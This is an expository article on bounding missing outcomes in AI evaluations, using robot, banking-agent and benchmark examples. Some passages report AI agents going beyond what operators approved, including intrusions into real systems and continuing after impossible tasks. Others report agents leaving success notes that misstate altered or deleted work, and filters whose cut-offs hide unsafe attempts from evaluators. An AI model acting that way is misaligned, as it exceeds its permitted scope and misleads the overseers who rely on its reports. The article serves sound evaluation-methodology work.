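If the hospital's evaluators could replay all 12 takeovers and the robot hit someone in 3 of the replays, the unsafe rate for the robot alone would be 0.6% (3/500), with no range. If they could replay only 8 and saw 2 hits, 4 episodes would remain unresolved and the rate would be between 0.4% and 1.2%.

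These results are reliable only if the replay is accurate. The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's memory and its queued commands. The simulator also has to reproduce the physics and the behaviour of any people nearby after the takeover. A real corridor has no saved state, so evaluators would have to reconstruct the scene from sensor logs and guess whether the person in front of the robot would have stepped aside. Liu and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, with a limited set of disturbances, and say that a change in sensors, hardware timing or tasks would require new tests.

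If the robot's software chooses its movements partly at random, a replay with different random numbers may end differently from the run the attendant interrupted. One replay per takeover still gives a fair estimate of the average over many takeovers, but it doesn't show what would have happened in any particular case.

Replay is much easier for a model that only writes text, because researchers can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) did this for a mechanism that steers a model away from medical errors as it writes. Reviewers or judging software then labeled each answer "error", "safe" or "uncertain".

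Of the answers that were errors without the mechanism, 12.58% became safe with it, and 25.03% became either safe or uncertain. If "uncertain" means that nobody could tell whether the answer was wrong, the mechanism corrected between 12.58% and 25.03% of the errors. Running both versions showed what the model would have written without the mechanism, but about half of the apparent improvement comes from answers labelled uncertain.

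### Asking people to judge

When an episode cannot be replayed, evaluators can ask experts to judge from the record how it would have ended. This method, called adjudication, replaces a missing outcome with an opinion. Yang and colleagues accept it only where the evaluators can justify the assumptions behind the judgment, and they want the basis for each decision reported with the counts.

Liu and colleagues had two annotators watch runs that had failed without any planned disturbance and mark when the trouble first became visible and the last moment the robot could have recovered. The annotators did not see the monitor's scores, so its alarms could not influence them. For the disturbed runs, Liu and colleagues instead tested when recovery was still possible by trying repairs at different times and recording which ones worked.

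The annotators could see how each run ended, but an expert judging a takeover of the hospital robot sees only the footage up to that point and knows that the attendant thought it necessary to step in. Evaluators can hide the attendant's decision from the experts by cutting the footage just before the takeover and mixing in clips from uninterrupted deliveries. Because the endings of the uninterrupted deliveries are known, evaluators can also use those clips to measure how often the experts are right, although these deliveries are probably easier to judge than the ones that worried the attendant.

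A case should stay unresolved if the experts disagree on it or can't judge it. If the experts confidently judge 7 of the 12 takeovers safe and 1 unsafe, the range becomes 0.2% to 1.0%, provided all 8 judgments are correct.

### When a safety stop is a known failure

Researchers do not always need to know what would have happened if no one had stepped in. In a separate test, Yi and colleagues ran a robot policy called π0.5 on 40 tasks in which they planned to move the container where the object had to go. The policy succeeded in 36, and a safety stop ended one of the others. They count that run as unsuccessful because the task requires a completed run, and they would do so even if the object had ended up in the right place.

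The success rate is therefore exactly 90%, with no missing outcomes. If the question were whether the policy would have succeeded without the stop, the run's outcome would be missing and the rate would be between 90% and 92.5%.

In the same study, Yi and colleagues did treat another kind of missing data as unknown. They recorded whether each planned disturbance had a physical effect, but this check was missing in 696 of the 801 runs of the original program, and they did not assume that the disturbance had worked in those runs. The other 105 runs had a verified effect. No disturbance was applied in 170 runs, so at most 631 could have had an effect. The true share is therefore between 13% (105 of 801) and 79% (631 of 801).

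### A public record with unknown outcomes

Records from outside the laboratory are less detailed. Companies that test self-driving vehicles report disengagements, the moments when a driver or a fallback system takes control. Yang and colleagues caution that these records vary with reporting practice and operating conditions. A company with few disengagements may have a better vehicle, test on easier roads or define disengagement more narrowly.

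The competing-hazards paper collected 22 published reports of AI agents going beyond what their operators had approved, nearly all of them during tests, training or internal use. It classified the reports by whether the agent carried on or stopped, and counted those that left this out. Thirteen reports state that the agent carried on, 5 don't mention it, and 4 describe something else. In one of those 4, Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. In another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the agent tried to give up seven more times.

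During the audit, two people independently coded whether the agent carried on, and they agreed in 77% of cases. The paper then adopted a stricter rule, which counts only an explicit statement as evidence that the agent carried on and treats the 5 silent reports as unknown. Under that rule, the agent carried on in most of the reported incidents, between 13/22 (59%) and 18/22 (82%). Dropping the silent reports would give 13/17 (76%).

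The unknowns matter more when we ask how many incidents involved an impossible task. Six reports document a task that the agent could not have completed within its permitted scope, and 9 don't show whether it could. Impossible tasks therefore played a part in at least 6 of the 22 incidents and possibly in 15, so we can't tell whether they played a part in a minority of the incidents or in most of them.

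### Events that nobody reported

These ranges describe only the 22 reported incidents. Each unknown outcome belongs to a listed incident, so it can add at most one to the count. Unreported incidents are missing from both the count and the denominator, so the bounds do not account for them.

Suppose another 22 incidents never became public. The agent might have carried on in all of them or in none, so the share for all 44 would be between 30% (13/44) and 91% (40/44). With more unreported incidents, the range would approach 0% to 100%. Evaluators can't calculate the range without a limit on the number of unreported incidents, and the reports don't include one.

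Some incidents are probably missing. In one of the 22 incidents, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and the incident became public on 24 September, so a list of public incidents would have lacked it for more than three months. Reports also tend to describe the attempt that got through, and they don't include how many earlier attempts the system's barriers had blocked.

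The hospital's evaluators are in a better position because they know there were 500 deliveries. They can rely on that count only if the robot logs every delivery when it starts. If attendants instead fill in a form at the end and skip it after a bad trip, the missing deliveries are not counted among the m unresolved episodes, so the upper bound of 2.4% can be too low.

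## How often do the bounds change a published conclusion?

In the AI studies below, the main direction of the result usually held after allowing for missing outcomes, but the difference often became smaller or lost statistical support. A difference can keep the same sign however the missing outcomes are filled in and still be small enough to be due to chance. In a review of medical trials, more than half of the significant results lost their significance under the harshest assumption about missing outcomes.

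The AI studies can't show how often the bounds change a published conclusion in AI research, because they are a handful of papers whose authors chose to examine their missing data, not a representative sample of evaluations. Most also measure how well a model does a task or predicts an answer, rather than how often it does something unsafe.

### A ranking that no assignment could change

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested an AI banking assistant with simulated customers. The three configurations differed in the checks made before the assistant could change a customer's account. Configuration A only checked that the proposed change was properly formed and that the assistant had consulted a policy. Configuration B also asked the language model that ran the assistant whether to allow the change, block it or hold it for review. Configuration C put that question to a different model, which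 could only choose from fixed categories.

The study measured whether the assistant completed the customer's task, which is a capability. A configuration that blocked every change would harm no accounts but would score badly.

The banking study planned 1,080 trials, 47 of which (4.4%) have no known outcome. Its main part gave each configuration 90 tasks with three trials per task. Because the study measures success, the worst case counts every missing trial as a failure.

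| Configuration | Planned trials | Known successes | Missing | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 121 | 10 | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| B | 270 | 81 | 7 | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| C | 270 | 70 | 7 | 25.9% | 28.5% |

The three intervals don't overlap, so A beats B and B beats C whatever happened in the missing trials. With equal numbers of planned trials, the leader stays ahead if its lead in known successes is larger than the number of outcomes missing for its rival. B leads C by 11 successes, and C is missing 7 outcomes. C's completion rate is between 1.48 and 6.67 percentage points below B's.

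Khatchadourian also compared B and C on the 77 tasks where all six trials had known outcomes. On those tasks, C's rate was 3.03 points lower, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 7.79 points lower to 1.73 points higher. This interval includes zero and the bounds don't, but the two results are compatible because the interval measures sampling uncertainty, while the bounds measure how much the missing outcomes could change the result.

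The bounds show that B completed at least four more trials than C in this test, so its lead on these 90 tasks is certain. They don't allow for sampling error, as the bootstrap does, and C might do as well or better on other tasks. But the bootstrap covers only the tasks with complete data, which may differ from the 13 it leaves out.

Anyone choosing a configuration for future customers has to allow for both sampling uncertainty and missing outcomes. The bootstrap interval extends about 4.8 points on either side of its estimate, and adding even half of that margin to the bound of −1.48 points would raise it above zero.

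The 14 missing outcomes, out of 540 (2.6%), did rule out all of the study's planned confirmatory tests. The analysis plan allowed a formal test of C against B only if every trial of both configurations had a known outcome. The missing outcomes affected 13 tasks, so Khatchadourian did not report that test. The plan allowed the tests against A only if the first test found a difference, so they were ruled out too, even though A's lead over B is at least 12 points however the missing outcomes are assigned. The paper therefore presents the comparisons as descriptive.

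### An input limit that removed long trials

In the main trials, the assistant received the bank documents relevant to each task. In a smaller set, it had to find them itself with BM25, a standard keyword search method. Each configuration had 60 of these trials, and 21 of the 180 outcomes (11.7%) are missing: 13 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. Of the 21, 18 are missing because the harness did not send the assistant's model requests larger than 500,000 bytes.

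| Configuration | Known successes | Missing | Worst case | Best case | After dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 13 | 25.0% | 46.7% | 31.9% |
| B | 8 | 3 | 13.3% | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| C | 9 | 5 | 15.0% | 23.3% | 16.4% |

A narrowly stays in first place because it leads C by six known successes and C is missing five outcomes. The order of B and C is uncertain. C has one more known success than B, but C is missing five outcomes and B is missing three, so C could be anywhere from 3.3 percentage points worse than B to 10 points better.

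Requests grow as documents and dialogue accumulate, so the limit probably removes the longest trials. It may also remove different kinds of trial from each configuration. Configuration A lost the most trials, perhaps because it had no second model whose repeated refusals could end a trial early. Khatchadourian warns that comparing only complete cases here means comparing materially different populations.

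As with time limits, the number of missing outcomes depends on the estimand. If the estimand concerns the assistant with the 500,000-byte limit in place, the 18 trials are known failures and only three outcomes are missing.

### Approving what the rules forbid

Another part of *DFAH-Bench* comes closer to measuring safety. Khatchadourian gave the judging models from B and C 108 fixed situations, three times each. In a third of the situations, the bank's rules permit the proposed action, and in another third they forbid it. In the rest, a required piece of evidence is missing, so the right verdict is to hold the action for review.

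B's judge matched the rules in 82.6% of its usable answers and C's judge in 54.5%. Missing answers can't explain this gap. Counting them all as wrong gives 80.6% for B and 54.0% for C, and counting them all as right gives 83.0% for B and 54.9% for C.

Some wrong verdicts aren't unsafe, because they only delay a permitted action. The published counts are detailed enough to bound the approvals separately. Each cell of the table covers 108 requests.

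| Judge | Approved a forbidden action | Approved without required evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 known, 5 missing: 1.9% to 6.5% | 6 known, 1 missing: 5.6% to 6.5% |
| C | 0 known, 2 missing: 0% to 1.9% | 36 known, none missing: 33.3% |

If only approving a forbidden action counts as unsafe, C is safer than B, and the missing answers could at most produce a tie. If approving an action without the required evidence also counts, C is much more dangerous. It wrongly approved between 16.7% and 17.6% of the 216 requests, compared with between 3.7% and 6.5% for B. The ranking therefore depends on which events count as unsafe, and the missing answers can't reverse it under either definition. These rates apply only to the constructed situations, and no outside expert has checked the labels.

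Dropping the missing answers would have been more misleading in a follow-up test based on a single task about a referral offer. In 40 requests, the judge had no way to know the current date, so it couldn't tell whether the offer had expired. B's judge approved 20, asked for a review in 3 and ran out of output space in the other 17. Dropping those 17 gives an approval rate of 87%, but the bounds run from 50% to 92.5%. C's judge approved all 40, so it did worse than B's however the missing answers are filled in, even though more than 40% of B's answers were missing.

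### A reduction that shrank

In the banking trials, few outcomes were missing and the leads were fairly large. The missing share is much higher in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), which tests whether language models take their own weaknesses into account when they act. Wang gave 16 models two-part tasks, with each part drawing on a different area, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. An area counts as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there, in an earlier experiment, was below its own median. For each part, the model can answer by itself, use a tool or pass it on.

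The outcome is the confident failure rate:

confident failure rate = (weak-area parts that the model answered alone and got wrong) / (all weak-area parts)

When the models made their own decisions, the average rate was 60.0%. When an external program used the earlier scores to decide which parts a model could answer alone, the rate fell by 76% to 14.3%.

The measure is relevant to safety because it counts cases in which a model should have sought help and didn't. But the failures are wrong answers to constructed tasks, not harm. When the program passes part of a task to a person or tool, that part stops counting as a confident failure, even if the recipient gets it wrong. In a separate check of 540 such parts, the recipients were right only 50.2% of the time. At that accuracy, the share of parts answered correctly rises from 37.3% to 47.5%, a much smaller improvement than one would expect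 from the headline result.

Wang reports that 28.02% of the parts in this experiment had no outcome because calls to the models failed. Wang also found signs that these outcomes were not missing completely at random, so the paper recalculates the reduction in several ways. The last column of the table is calculated directly from the two average rates in each row.

| Treatment of missing outcomes | Models decide | Program decides | Published reduction | Reduction from the two averages |
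|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 64.50% | 18.90% | 72.9% | 70.7% |
| Counted as incorrect | 70.59% | 34.85% | 55.5% | 50.6% |
| Known outcomes reweighted | 64.63% | 18.89% | 72.9% | 70.8% |

The published reductions don't match the reductions calculated from the averages beside them. Wang probably calculated a reduction for each model and then averaged those, since the column is labeled as a mean reduction. Suppose one model's rate falls from 80% to 40% and another's from 40% to 4%. Their reductions are 50% and 90%, which average 70%. But the average rate falls from 60% to 22%, a reduction of 63%. Both calculations are legitimate, but readers need to know which one was used. The reductions in the paper's main text are slightly different, at 73.5% with missing outcomes dropped and 55.9% with them counted as incorrect.

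The missing share is also unclear. Counting missing outcomes as incorrect raises the rate under the external program from 18.90% to 34.85%, which requires about a fifth of the outcomes to be missing. But in the same paper's description of the dataset, failed calls make up roughly 3–4% of the records for the models that stayed in the study, too few to produce that increase.

Reweighting barely changes the result, but it can't correct for informative missingness. Counting every missing outcome as incorrect doesn't give the worst case for the comparison, because it applies the same rule to both conditions.

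A wider analysis, which allows for outcomes missing not at random, gives a reduction in confident failures of 12.3% to 77.8%. Wang calls this a moderate bound, so the full worst-case range would be at least as wide. The evidence still favours the external program, but the missing data make the size of the reduction uncertain.

### Small differences leave little room for gaps

Even a few missing outcomes can matter when the reported difference is tiny. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests how well nine language models predict people's survey answers. One analysis compares six ways of describing a person to a model. The shortest description contains only demographic facts, while others add the person's earlier survey answers, a self-description or a summary of it. The six descriptions form 15 pairs, so nine models and two repetitions give 270 comparisons,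 all on the same 430 people.

The outcome is the prediction error, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over each person's questions. The main estimates use only questions that the model answered validly with both descriptions. To compute the bounds, Chidichimo and colleagues let the error on every unanswered question take any value from 0 to 1, then resampled the people to account for sampling error.

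The main improvements passed both steps. Adding earlier answers and a summary to the demographic facts reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's error by 0.047 in one repetition and 0.041 in the other, and reduced Claude Opus 5's error by 0.027 and 0.028. In all four cases, the range for the change in error stayed below zero even with sampling error included.

For Mistral Small, the extra information seemed to make predictions worse. Its error rose by 0.015 and 0.012, and both original confidence intervals excluded zero. The bounds for the 430 people also stayed above zero, so the increase in this sample remains whatever errors are assigned to the unanswered questions. Adding sampling error widens the ranges to −0.005 to 0.032 and −0.005 to 0.030, so the direction of the change is in doubt only when missing answers and sampling error are considered together.

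A short calculation shows how little room such a small difference leaves. Let d be the increase in error on complete question pairs, and s the share of pairs with a missing answer. In the worst case, every incomplete pair has a difference of −1, so the increase over all pairs is

(1 − s) × d − s

If the complete pairs show an average increase of d and a share s of all pairs is incomplete, the worst-case bound on the increase is positive only if s is less than d/(1 + d). An increase of 0.015 is therefore guaranteed to keep its sign only if fewer than 1.5% of the pairs are incomplete, while the limit for an increase of 0.20 is about 17%. A known answer in an incomplete pair rules out some of the extreme values, so the sign can still be guaranteed with a somewhat larger share of incomplete pairs.

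Sometimes too few answers remain for any useful estimate. One personality questionnaire includes the item "Tell the truth", and respondents rate how well the phrase describes them. Gemma 4 31B gave no rating in 478 of 512 requests and replied with a request for a phrase to rate, apparently because it treated the item as an instruction. The benchmark generally requires valid answers to at least 90% of requests for each item, so it gives no estimate for Gemma on that set of traits. Bounds on the item's average rating would have covered 93% of the scale.

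### Conclusions that were already uncertain

If a result wasn't statistically significant to begin with, bounds can't make it lose significance. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked language models to write the harness they use to play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Each model then revised its harness twice, using records of its play on five games. The researchers also measured the capability of every version on 20 held-out games.

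Across 27 harnesses, two revisions raised the average held-out score by 2.80 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, which includes zero. Ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, more than the average gain. Lehmann and Vahdati conclude that the revisions do not reliably help on new games. Because this conclusion is cautious, uncertainty about individual runs is very unlikely to overturn it.

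Their other main finding is more sensitive to how the games with execution problems are handled. Scores rose by 5.62 points more on the five games used for revision than on the held-out games, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Some runs had needed recovery from execution problems. When the researchers excluded the affected games, the difference fell to 4.21 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 8.87, which just includes zero. This check drops the affected games instead of bounding their scores, so it can't show how far the result could move if those games were unlike the rest.

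### How often medical results lose significance

To find out how often missing outcomes threaten published conclusions, researchers have to choose studies by a rule that doesn't depend on how the authors handled their missing data. Akl, Briel and colleagues did this for medicine in *Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up in randomised controlled trials (LOST-IT)* (*BMJ*, 2012). They searched the 2005 to 2007 issues of five leading general medical journals for randomised trials with a statistically significant result on a yes-or-no outcome that matters to patients.

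The review found 235 eligible reports. Among those that gave the share of patients lost to follow-up, the median was 6%. The review then recalculated the trials' results under different assumptions about these patients' outcomes.

| Assumption about patients lost to follow-up | Share of trials no longer significant |
|---|---|
| None had the event | 19% |
| All had the event | 17% |
| All had it in the treatment group, none in the control group | 58% |
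| Less extreme assumptions, with relatively more events among those lost from the treatment group | 0% to 33% |

Assumptions that treat both groups alike overturn fewer than one result in five, while assuming opposite outcomes for the two groups overturns 58%. That figure doesn't estimate how many trials were wrong, because nobody expects every missing patient in one group to have had the event and none in the other. The range from 0% to 33% is a better guide to how many results were realistically at risk.

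The next table shows the AI results beside the medical ones. The AI studies use different outcomes and robustness tests, so counting how many passed would be meaningless.

| Study | What it measures | Missing outcomes | Original result | Result after allowing for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian, main trials | Task completion (capability) | 24 of 810 (3.0%) | C 3.03 points below B on complete tasks; interval includes zero | C 1.48 to 6.67 points below B in the planned trials; ranking holds |
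| Khatchadourian, keyword search | Task completion (capability) | 21 of 180 (11.7%) | C 1.85 points above B on complete tasks | From 3.33 points below to 10 points above; order of B and C open |
| Khatchadourian, rule test | Correct permission verdicts (closest to safety) | 11 of 648 (1.7%) | B 82.6%, C 54.5% | B 80.6–83.0%, C 54.0–54.9% |
| Wang | Confident wrong answers (related to safety) | 28.02% of parts | 72.9% reduction | 55.5% if missing counts as incorrect; 12.3–77.8% in the wider analysis |
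| Chidichimo and colleagues, Mistral Small | Prediction of survey answers | At most 13.4% for any one question | Error up by 0.015 and 0.012 | Still up in the sample; direction uncertain with sampling error |
| Lehmann and Vahdati | Game scores (capability) | Some games affected by recovery | Gain 5.62 points larger on games used for revision | 4.21 points without the affected games; interval includes zero |
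| Akl and colleagues | Patient outcomes | Median 6% of patients | All significant | 17–19% lose significance under one rule, 58% under the opposite assignment |

None of the main AI results in the table is an unsafe rate. Among the studies with bounds, the clearest safety measure is the attack success rate reported by Karamchandani and colleagues. The effect of changing the wording on that rate kept the same sign when missing outcomes were assigned opposite values.

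The medical percentages can't be used to estimate the missing AI figure either. Akl and colleagues included only significant results and checked whether they stayed significant, so their test reflects both missing outcomes and sampling error. The difference between banking configurations B and C would have been excluded because its interval included zero from the start. AI evaluations also lose outcomes for different reasons, and repeating a failed model call is often easier than finding a missing patient.

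A comparable figure for AI would require a similar review of every eligible evaluation from a defined set of venues and dates, whether or not its authors mentioned missing trials. Poor reporting would limit that review too. Even in the leading medical journals, 31 of the 235 reports (13%) did not state whether any patients had been lost to follow-up.

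## What can be done when the bounds are too wide to decide?

The 500-trial agent, with 5 known unsafe trials and 25 missing outcomes, has an unsafe rate between 1% and 6%. If the company's release limit is 2%, the verdict depends on the 25 missing outcomes. The company can try to find out what happened in those trials or make an assumption about them. If neither works, it has to decide using the interval.

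### Are the extremes worth reporting?

Critics of worst-case bounds find it implausible that all 25 missing trials were unsafe when only about 1% of the known ones were. They add that such an extreme assumption can make any test inconclusive. With 25 of 500 outcomes missing, the worst-case bound is at least 5%, so even an agent that never did anything unsafe could not be shown to meet a 2% limit.

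A comparison in *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) supports this complaint. Pan and Wang gave professional design work to two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. In the 28 task conditions where both agents had scores, about a quarter of the score's weight was not measured. Claude Code led by 0.056 on the measured part. If the unmeasured part could take any value, Claude Code's score is between 0.711 and 0.968 and Codex's is between 0.655 and 0.912. Claude Code could therefore be anywhere from 0.201 behind to 0.313 ahead, a range that gives a buyer almost no help in choosing between them.

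Defenders reply that the interval shows what the data establish without assumptions. Manski argues that scientists who want people to trust what they know should also state what they don't know. He adds that conclusions can win wider agreement when they rest on weaker assumptions. A company and its critics can agree that the agent's unsafe rate was between 1% and 6%, even if they disagree about whether the missing trials resembled the rest. Manski also says that researchers still prefer single numbers because science rewards strong, novel findings and the public wants simple analyses that lead to clear recommendations.

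The critics are right that the worst case is not a forecast, and a company that treats 6% as its best estimate has misread it. But the counts alone can't show that 6% is less likely than 1.05%, as the defenders point out. How likely it is that all 25 missing trials were unsafe depends on why their outcomes are missing. It would be unlikely after a power cut, but not if a filter cut the agent off each time it began to write a destructive command. Evaluators can often find evidence about the cause, and sometimes about the outcomes themselves.

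### Reading logs and changing judges

Reading the logs is usually the easiest way to recover an outcome, but evaluators should not rely on the agent's own account of its work. Pan and Wang describe an earlier check of their scoring in which the agent's work was altered but its notes claiming success were left in place. In one case the output files were deleted, and in another the original image replaced the edited one. The first version of the judge gave both cases 5 out of 5, while a version that examined the files and ignored the notes gave them 0 and 1.

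Records from the systems the agent acted on are more reliable. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether business agents respect a company's permission rules, for instance when someone asks them to approve a payment. The simulated company's services logged every action, and the scoring program checked for harm using deterministic tests of logs, messages and files. A separate judge model, which assessed whether the agent had noticed the problem, returned no usable verdict in nine runs. The safety outcomes of those runs were still known, and three were harmful. If the safety score had depended on the judge, dropping the nine runs would have excluded all three harmful outcomes.

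If a judge refuses to score a trial, another judge may score it, as happened in the relevance test described earlier. The second judge may apply a different standard, so evaluators should also have it rescore some trials the first judge scored and check how often the two judges agree.

Even the same judge can give the same output different scores. Pan and Wang had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore seven pairs of outputs under revised rules. In one text-ranking task, the two systems' scores rose from 16 and 68 to 100 each, although the outputs were the same. The judge scored each pair twice, with the order of the two outputs reversed, and one output received 59.1 the first time and 89.1 the second. A recovered verdict may therefore depend as much on the judge as on the trial.

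### Why a successful rerun does not reveal the original outcome

Evaluators often rerun a failed trial. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, the rerun is a new trial of the same task, and it can end safely even if the original would not have.

Reruns can still help to estimate the long-run unsafe rate if the original trials stopped for reasons unrelated to what the agent was doing. After a power cut, for example, the reruns are as likely to be unsafe as the lost trials were. In *PACE*, a study of a defence against attacks on agents, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran ten cases that had failed because of a dependency problem. They used the same configuration and merged the results back in, so all 200 cases had scores. These reruns seem reasonable substitutes because a dependency problem probably has little to do with how the agent behaves.

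Reruns are misleading when the agent's behaviour caused the failure. Suppose an agent tries a destructive command in 10 of 100 trials, and a filter cuts off every one of those 10. The evaluators have 90 safe trials and 10 missing outcomes. If they rerun the 10 until each one finishes, they get 10 more safe trials, because the filter cuts off any rerun in which the agent tries the command. They then report an unsafe rate of 0%, although the agent tried the command in 10% of the original trials.

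Before they see any outcomes, evaluators also need to decide which failures qualify for a rerun, how many attempts to allow and which attempt counts. If they can choose the attempt afterwards, they can make an unsafe agent look safe. An agent that is unsafe in 30% of its attempts at a task will be safe in at least one of three independent attempts 97% of the time.

*DRAFT-Bench* shows what can happen when the rule for counting reruns is chosen after the results are known. In one part of the study, agents questioned a simulated customer about a design job in 20 scenarios. An agent succeeded if it obtained every critical detail, and at least 80% of all the unknown details, within eight replies. Claude Code succeeded in 16 of the 17 scenarios that gave a usable result, and infrastructure failures spoiled the other three. Pan and Wang already knew all of these outcomes, and those of the reruns,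 when they adopted an amendment that counts the first rerun of each spoiled scenario. Two of these three reruns succeeded, so the result became 18 out of 20.

Codex running Astra had succeeded in 17 of the 20 scenarios. From the original record, we know only that Claude Code succeeded in between 16 and 19, so it could be anywhere from one behind Codex to two ahead. Under the amendment its total is 18, which puts it one ahead. Counting the three lost scenarios as failures would have made its total 16, one behind. Anyone who knows the outcomes can see which system each rule would favour, even if this doesn't influence their choice of rule.

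Pan and Wang disclose that the amendment came after the results, report the figures with and without it, and apply the same rule to all three scenarios. They also keep the failed rerun instead of using a later successful one that would have raised the total to 19. These precautions prevent them from picking the best attempt for each scenario, but not from picking a convenient rule. They treat the one-scenario lead as a small descriptive difference. In a second set of 19 scenarios the order reversed, with Codex succeeding in all 19 and Claude Code in 16.

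### Following up a random sample

If recovering every outcome would take too much work, evaluators can randomly pick some of the trials with missing outcomes and investigate only those. For example, an engineer might rebuild the final state of a crashed sandbox from its disk. The choice has to be random because the outcomes that are easiest to recover may not be typical.

Suppose the evaluators draw 10 of the 25 missing trials and find out the original outcome of each. The table shows what they could then conclude about the unsafe rate in all 500 trials.

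| Unsafe among the 10 | Estimated rate | Bounds with 15 still missing | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.2% to 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.4% to 4.4% | 3.2% |

The upper limit relies on the random draw. If 6 of the 25 missing trials were unsafe, the chance of drawing ten safe ones would be

C(19,10)/C(25,10) ≈ 2.8%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 5 were unsafe, the chance would be 5.7%. After ten safe results, the evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that at most 5 of the 25 were unsafe. That puts the rate at no more than 10/500, just within the 2% limit. To be certain of this, they would have to find 20 safe outcomes among the 25.

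If exactly one of the ten results is unsafe, the evaluators still can't reach a verdict, because the estimate is 1.5% but the upper limit is 2.6%. If they can't establish the outcome of one of the ten, they should count it as unsafe when they calculate the upper limit. Expert opinion can be used in place of a recovered outcome, as with the takeovers of the hospital robot, but it is weaker evidence.

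The upper limits in the table allow for the possibility that the ten trials don't represent the 25, but not that the 500 trials don't represent the agent's long-run behaviour. Even if all 25 missing trials turned out to be safe, the exact 95% upper limit for 5 unsafe trials in 500 would be about 2.1%, so a company that wants 95% confidence in a long-run rate below 2% needs more trials.

### Tipping points and limits on risk

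When evaluators can't recover the outcomes, they can ask how many of the missing trials would have to be unsafe to change the verdict. This is a tipping-point analysis. If u of the 25 were unsafe, the agent exceeds the 2% limit when

(5 + u)/500 > 0.02

which means that u is more than 5. With 6 unsafe missing trials, the observed rate is 2.2%, so the tipping point is 6 of 25, or 24%.

Calculating the tipping point requires no assumption about the missing trials, but anyone who passes the agent is assuming that fewer than 24% of them were unsafe. That is plausible if a network outage stopped the trials, but hard to accept if most of them ended when the agent asked for administrator access.

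Evaluators can also assume that the missing trials are at most r times as likely to be unsafe as the known ones. The formula given earlier for the true rate then gives an upper bound for this agent of 1.26% if r is 5, 1.53% if r is 10 and exactly 2% if r is 19.

The value of r has to come from outside the test, such as from an earlier evaluation of a similar agent in which evaluators recovered the missing outcomes. The method fails when no known trial was unsafe, because r times an unsafe rate of zero is zero. In that case, evaluators can instead assume a maximum unsafe rate among the missing trials, such as 10%.

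### Weighting and imputation

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to trials with known outcomes if outcomes are often missing for trials of the same kind. Each weight is one divided by the estimated probability that a trial of that kind has a known outcome. In the earlier breakdown by task, 80 of the 100 file tasks had known outcomes, and 3 of those were unsafe. Among the other 400 tasks, 395 had known outcomes, and 2 of those were unsafe. The weights are 100/80, or 1.25, for the file tasks and 400/395, or about 1.013, for the others. The weighted number of unsafe trials is 3 × 1.25 + 2 × 1.013, or about 5.78 out of 500, which gives a rate of 1.16%.

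This estimate assumes that within each type of task, the missing trials were as risky as the known ones. It also requires some known outcomes for every type. If the file tasks crashed because of what the agent was doing, the weights don't correct for that. The weighted estimate in the *MIRROR* study has the same limitation.

Multiple imputation replaces each missing outcome with a random draw from a model of the known trials. Evaluators do this many times, analyse each completed dataset and average the results. They also add the variation between the datasets to the standard error, so the final interval reflects some of the uncertainty about the missing outcomes. If the model uses only the type of task, each missing file task has about a 3.75% chance of being unsafe and each of the others about 0.5%. The missing trials then add 0.78 unsafe trials on average, which again gives an unsafe rate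 of 1.16%.

The two methods agree because they make the same assumption, so running both does not provide an independent check. Evaluators can make imputation more cautious by assigning the missing trials a higher risk than the model predicts, which is another way to run a tipping-point analysis.

| Method | Assumption about the missing trials | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | 1% to 6% |
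| Limit on relative risk | At most ten times as risky as the known trials | 1% to 1.53% |
| Weighting or imputation by task type | As risky as known trials of the same type | 1.16% |
| Dropping | As risky as the known trials overall | 1.05% |

Only the bounds leave open whether the system meets the 2% limit. The system passes in every other row, but each pass is no more reliable than the assumption behind it.

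### Using an imperfect reading of the record

Sometimes a trial's record is complete and only the verdict is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) proposes having a language model read every record, including those with known outcomes. The readings can be inaccurate, as long as, among trials with the same true outcome and recorded facts, they are unrelated to whether the outcome is missing.

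Suppose the model flags 4 of the 5 known unsafe trials (80%), 47 of the 470 known safe ones (10%) and 6 of the 25 missing ones (24%). If b is the unsafe rate among the missing trials, then

0.8 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b) = 0.24

so b is 20%, or 5 of the 25. This puts the agent exactly at the 2% limit. The estimate is fragile because the 80% comes from only five trials. With two possible outcomes and an informative reading, the equation gives a single number. When an outcome has several levels, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the readings may only narrow the bounds. In partly simulated tests based on real customer-service conversations, Chen and colleagues found that the readings made the intervals about 89% narrower.

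The assumption is reasonable for those conversations, because the full text is available even when the customer leaves no rating. It could also hold when a judge refuses to score a complete run. It is much less plausible for crashes, because a crash cuts the record short and the model may fail to detect danger that would have appeared in the full record.

### Is a fixed tolerance for missing outcomes enough?

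Some evaluators instead set a maximum share of technical failures. In *PACE*, Li and colleagues set the limit at 5% for each reported cell (one result in a table) before their main run. Technical failures include timeouts that persist after retries and sandboxes that can't recover. If a cell exceeds the limit, they remove it from the primary table and list it elsewhere with the causes. They also record the number of failures with each rate, so readers of those records can calculate the bounds.

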